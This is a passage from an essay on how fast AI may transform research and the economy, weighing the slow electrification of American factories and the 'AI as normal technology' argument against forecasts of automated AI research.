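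AI may be able to do most of the job without being good at asking profound new questions. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, points out that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while showing little ability to ask such questions. Patel expects the ability to solve well-defined problems to matter even more in AI research, because developers want to know whether a method works more than why. Anthropic takes a similar view, according to The Decoder. It says that advances like the transformer come years apart and most progress in between is incremental, and that it is unclear whether today's training methods could give AI the judgement to make the larger advances.

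If people still had to do 5% of the work at their old speed, AI could make research at most 20 times as fast. Most of that gain would come before AI had any judgement of its own, but any further speedup would require AI to learn the last skill it lacked.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tries to estimate how long that wait might be. The post divides research judgement into two skills. One is knowing which results from small experiments will hold up in large ones, which developers can test. The other is knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. If the second skill improves a sixth as fast as the first, the model in the post predicts AI that outperforms the top experts in February 2029. If both improve equally fast, the date is June 2027. The dates depend on many uncertain assumptions, but one slow skill accounts for the whole difference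 of 20 months.

How much research speeds up when that skill arrives depends on how long people's decisions take compared with the experiments. Suppose improving a model requires ten days of computing and two days of human decisions. Removing the human decisions shortens the work from twelve days to ten, making research only 20% faster. If better-designed experiments have already cut the computing to one day, removing the same two days of decisions shortens the work from three days to one, making research three times as fast.

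## Is the slow spread of electricity a precedent for AI?

Even when AI can do a whole job, employers will have to put it to use, and past technologies suggest that this could take decades. American factories probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. People who expect AI to change the economy gradually often cite this delay. It is good evidence about how long firms take to reorganise, but it has little bearing on whether AI systems will improve in jumps, and it may not apply to an AI that can do the reorganising.

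### Why inventors and users wait for each other

Economists explain such delays with the theory of general-purpose technologies, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau credit them with the three traits that mark such a technology: it is widely used, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions.

Electricity spread slowly because using it required further inventions. Better motors make it more worthwhile to invent machines that use them. Those machines increase the demand for motors, which pays for further improvements. Since progress in motors and progress in machines depend on each other, both may be delayed.

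Suppose a motor company could spend $10,000 developing a motor small enough to fit on a lathe, and a lathe company could spend $10,000 developing a lathe to take it. If both go ahead, they earn $30,000 and split it equally, so each makes a profit of $5,000. If only one goes ahead, it earns $4,000, a loss of $6,000 after its costs. Each company should invest if it expects the other to, and otherwise wait.

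Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model also predicts that companies will invest too little even when none of them is waiting. The lathe company's orders help pay for better motors, which also benefit printers and weavers, but the lathe company earns nothing from those benefits.

Something like this happened with real machine tools. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, quotes an engineer who complained in 1904 that electric operation would make no permanent advance until manufacturers designed the motor and the tool for each other. By then, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

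### From one large motor to many small ones

*The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David, made factory electrification the standard example of a technology whose benefits come slowly. Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually powered a factory. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of every floor, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

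Electric power replaced this system in three stages:

1. **One motor for the whole factory.** From the 1880s, some owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept all the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. **One motor for each group of machines.** From the early 1890s, some factories used several motors, each turning a short shaft. Managers could now shut down one department without stopping the others.
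3. **One motor for each machine.** A few manufacturers tried this before 1900, but it did not become the usual method until after the First World War. It removed the shafts altogether.

Replacing one engine with one motor gained little because power was a small part of a factory's costs. Even driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by only 20–25%, and fuel made up about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. In the 1880s and early 1890s, steam engines were still cheaper to run than motors in plants that needed a lot of power.

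Giving every machine its own motor allowed owners to redesign the factory. They could arrange machines in the order of the work rather than in rows beneath a shaft. With no belts overhead, they could install cranes and skylights. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and cheaper. A broken motor stopped only one machine.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The manufacturers were early adopters describing their own successes, so the typical gain was probably smaller, but even a much smaller gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

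Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives figures for power and productivity. In the last two columns, 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors | From steam engines | From water | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 21% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 13% | 146 | 70 |
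| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 7% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 3% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 1% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the ten years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Electric motors already supplied over half the power by 1919, so the number of motors alone can't explain the timing. Factories changed how they used motors in the 1920s. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity to the growth in motors that drove machines on the factory floor.

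### Why the gains waited until the 1920s

David's main explanation for the slow spread of electricity, which *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, is that the old factories full of shafts and belts still worked, so it did not pay to scrap them. A former employee of a shoe factory in Maine told Devine that the factory kept its shafts until 1962.

Giving every machine its own motor was also expensive. A motor that drove a group of machines could be fairly small, because the machines rarely all needed full power at once. Separate motors each had to be large enough for their own machine's peak, so together they often needed five to seven times as much capacity. Engineers argued for decades over whether this was worthwhile. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric thought the better choice depended on the details of each factory.

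Cheap power from utilities also came late. In 1909 most factory motors ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–1917, when the utilities' rates fell substantially.

David and Wright also stress changes in the labor market as a cause, and these had little to do with electricity. Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants were arriving each year, but the war and then new laws stopped them. After 1920, industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Firms became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced each other.

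The American surge may not be typical. Ristuccia and Solomou examined David and Wright's explanation in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002), and in 2014 they published a comparison of five industrial countries. They found no general boost to productivity from electrification. If they are right, electricity is a good precedent for slow adoption but a poor one for a large productivity gain afterward.

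Where electricity did raise productivity, the gains were not especially gradual. David and Wright estimate that output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.5% a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1% a year from 1919 to 1929. Each year of the 1920s therefore brought about 3.4 years of progress at the old rate, and by 1929 productivity was about 24 years ahead of its earlier trend. No single year brought close to ten years of progress at the old rate, so this was an acceleration rather than a discontinuity.

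The speed-up was also broad, occurring in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. David and Wright compare this to yeast, which makes a whole loaf rise, as opposed to mushrooms, which pop up here and there. Combining the industries into one measure didn't smooth out the change, because they sped up for some of the same reasons.

### Steam, computers and the productivity dip

Steam took even longer. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. In 2004 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity before 1830. Its largest contribution, about 0.38 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870.

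Steam spread slowly for a different reason. Devine points out that moving from water to steam did not require a new kind of factory, since either could turn the same shafts. Early steam engines were expensive to run, and they spread as engineers made them burn less coal. So a technology can spread slowly even if nobody has to reorganise anything.

Computers are the most recent case. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." At the time, computers provided a small share of the services of American business equipment. That share was about 0.6% in 1979, 14% in 1990 and 18% in 1992. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then by about 3% a year for the next decade.

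Whether the delays have kept getting shorter depends on when we start counting for computers. The delay was about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers, it was about 25 years if we count from the first microprocessor in 1971, but 44 if we count from the first commercial computers, around 1951. Three cases with debatable starting dates are not enough to predict the delay for AI.

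Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have proposed that productivity can appear to fall before it rises, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has a hundred workers who each make one unit a day, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its methods. Measured output falls to 90 units a day, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. When the redesign is finished, the ten return to production, and all hundred workers now make 1.2 units each. Measured output rises by 33%, from 90 to 120, although the firm's methods are only 20% better.

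Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that measured American productivity in 2017 would have been 15.9% higher if official statistics had included the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software.

Electrification fits this pattern only loosely. Output per hour never dipped. Output per unit of capital seems to fit better, since it halved between 1879 and 1919 and then recovered, but it had already fallen by 22% in the 1880s, when factories had hardly any motors. The theory is also hard to test on AI, because we would expect weak productivity growth both if firms were preparing for a surge and if AI were not very useful to them. To tell these apart, we need to know whether firms are redesigning their work.

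### AI as a "normal technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the pattern of electricity. Calling AI "normal", they write, "is not to understate its impact" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They mean that people should think of AI as a tool that society adapts to, as it did to electricity, and stop treating it as a separate species.

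*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument on a distinction between four stages. It illustrates each with an example from AI, and there are parallels in the history of factories.

| Stage | In factories | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The alternating-current motor (1888) | Large language models |
| Products | Lathes adapted to take a motor | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Printers who ran their presses from a motor | People who use AI to make simple apps |
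| Adaptation | Factories laid out around the flow of work | Software tailored to each person |

Each stage can take much longer than the one before. In an account published by O'Reilly, adaptation is the slowest stage because whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to change. The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that in uses where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. It also argues that exam-style tests measure progress in AI methods but are a poor guide to whether products are useful.

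One of its examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer reported good accuracy, but an independent study found that the tool missed two-thirds of cases. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Hospitals had good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

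The sepsis tool was a much simpler kind of AI than current systems, and the argument has since had to account for faster progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

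### Electricity jumped too

The slow spread of electricity doesn't conflict with the historical record of jumps, because that record concerns peak performance rather than how widely a technology is used. Electricity caused one of the largest jumps on the list. The electric telegraph cable laid across the Atlantic in 1858 carried short messages about 2,000 years ahead of trend. That was 25 years before factories began using electric motors.

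Electric motors may also have improved suddenly. According to Devine, most direct-current motors before 1885 produced less than one horsepower. That year Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable and efficient motors above that size. By late 1886, 250 of them were running in American cities, the largest with 15 horsepower. AI Impacts did not study motors, and inventors had built some large experimental motors decades earlier, so we can't say how far ahead of trend Sprague's were. However large the improvement was, motors still supplied only about 0.3% of factory power in 1889.

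Other electrical measures followed different patterns. The efficiency of generating electricity rose more than fourfold between 1905 and 1955, or about 3% a year. The inflation-adjusted price of electric power fell faster over time, by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade, and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

Electricity therefore had at least one enormous jump, some steady improvement and some acceleration, while factories adopted it slowly throughout. AI capabilities could follow any of these paths and still take decades to transform the economy.

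However, some effects of a jump would not depend on adoption across the economy. A hacker with a much better AI model can use it the same day, without reorganising a factory or persuading a regulator. Slow adoption by ordinary firms might even make a jump more dangerous, if attackers adopt new models sooner than the firms they attack. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a similar concern, arguing that the United States must not slow down its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

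### Could AI install itself?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is like earlier technologies. AI's early effects could be gradual even if it later turned out to be very different. To judge whether AI will follow the old pattern, we have to check whether what delayed earlier technologies also delays AI.

Electricity spread slowly partly because factories needed new equipment. A factory owner who wanted a motor on every machine had to buy the motors, wire the building and often put up a new one. An office that wants to use AI mostly needs computers it already has, and it doesn't need a new building. The expensive equipment is in data centres, which customers share, much as they shared the generators in power stations. A shortage of computing power could still hold AI back, as a shortage of cheap electricity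 held back factories until about 1914.

Another reason electricity spread slowly was that engineers took decades to learn how best to arrange a factory around electric motors. An AI system can already write much of the software that connects it to a firm's records, and a better one might be able to redesign the firm's procedures.

That could break the deadlock in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. Suppose AI cuts the lathe company's development cost from $10,000 to $2,000. The lathe company then makes a $2,000 profit even if the motor company does nothing, so it has no reason to wait. The motor company can foresee this, so it invests too, even though its own costs haven't fallen.

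The most radical possibility is that AI replaces the people who would otherwise have to adapt to it. Steven Byrnes responds to people who expect slow adoption by pointing to skilled immigrants. The economy doesn't need decades to redesign itself around skilled immigrants, because they find out what a job requires and start doing it, or set up their own businesses.

American factories offer some support for this comparison. Between 1899 and 1909, a time of mass immigration, hours worked in manufacturing rose by 39% and output by 58%. Factories absorbed the new workers without a new way of organising production. But the workers needed buildings and machines. Factories' capital rose by 86%, and output per hour grew slowly. AI workers would instead need computing power, and robots for physical jobs.

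Electricity is a reasonable precedent for the AI of 2026, which mostly does parts of jobs. When an AI system can do nine-tenths of a job, somebody has to divide up the work, pass it back and forth and check it. Factories needed a similar kind of reorganisation to make use of electricity, and it took them a long time. AI that can fill a whole job needs less of this reorganisation, so electricity becomes a worse precedent as AI takes on the remaining parts of jobs.

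### Law, trust and know-how

Sceptics reply that even a very capable AI would face delays that it couldn't remove by working harder. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in an essay excerpted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), object to forecasters who treat artificial general intelligence as a universal solvent for human institutions.

Law is the clearest example, since an AI can prepare an application for a medical licence in seconds but can't make the regulator grant one. Law doesn't always slow adoption, though. American electrification sped up partly because political changes freed utilities from regulation by individual towns and made it easier for them to raise money. Governments that want the benefits of AI, or fear falling behind, could change their rules too.

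Trust takes time because rare failures are hard to rule out. Kapoor and Narayanan helped to write a paper, covered by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), which proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, since reliability has lagged behind. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, then:

highest plausible failure rate (with 95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ n

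To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a firm needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure. At a hundred cases a day, that takes 300 days. Developers now replace their best models every few months, so a cautious firm might never finish testing one before the next arrives. But firms can pool their results, and if the work can be simulated, thousands of copies of the system can run the trials in an afternoon. Establishing trust therefore delays adoption much longer in surgery, which is harder to simulate, than in bookkeeping.

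Firms also rely on unwritten knowledge, such as which supplier exaggerates or which machine often jams. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and provided free engineering help, because owning motors wasn't enough to make a factory more productive. AI would need to learn a firm's unwritten knowledge too. It could learn as a new employee does, but only if the firm gave it access to meetings and records and the staff were willing to help, which they might not be if they expected to lose their jobs.

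Physical processes set another limit. An AI may design a medical trial quickly, but a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. Many industries have few such processes, though, and the four obstacles are weakest in a new firm that sells software or advice over the internet. Such a firm has no old plant, no staff to retrain and few regulators. New factories adopted electric motors sooner than old factories did for a similar reason. If AI spreads mainly through new firms that take customers from old ones, the old firms' difficulties in adapting won't slow it down much.

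### How deeply do firms use AI now?

The number of users exaggerates how far AI has spread, because it includes people who ask a chatbot one question a week. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

More recent figures show wider but still shallow use. *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of firms used AI, far more than the 17% in the US Census Bureau's survey, probably in part because the Census Bureau counts small and large firms equally. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than 80% of firms said it had affected neither their productivity nor their employment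 over the previous three years.

An hour and a half is just under 4% of a 40-hour week. Electric motors supplied 5% of factory power in 1899, so by this very rough comparison AI was at about the same stage in early 2026. Electricity took 17 years to get there from the first sale of power in 1882, while ChatGPT was only about three years old. AI has spread much faster, but on this evidence it is still at a stage when electricity had little effect on productivity. The survey also came before most of the year's advances in AI agents, which can work for hours unattended, so hours of human use will become a worse measure as agents do more.

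The firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. For example, correcting for unrecorded improvements in quality adds about 0.65 percentage points a year to growth in American manufacturing productivity between 1997 and 2023.

Experiments can detect smaller effects, but they are becoming difficult to run. In early 2025 METR randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each of their tasks, and found that they took 19% longer with it. When METR repeated the experiment with some of the same programmers, they took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took only 4% less time. METR thinks these later figures probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the programmers kept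 some tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI.

The largest measured gains are at the companies that make AI. METR found that the pace of improvement at Anthropic has roughly doubled, a far larger gain than any reported by ordinary firms. Similarly, the first large factory to drive its machines in groups with electric motors was probably General Electric's own plant in Schenectady, New York, which had 43 motors at work by early 1892. The company had plenty of motors and engineers, and good reason to show customers what the motors could do. American manufacturing as a whole still took until about 1919 to get half its power from electricity. Anthropic is an equally favourable case, since its work is mostly software and its staff know the technology better than almost anyone. Its gains are therefore a poor guide to how soon a hospital or a building firm will see the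 same.
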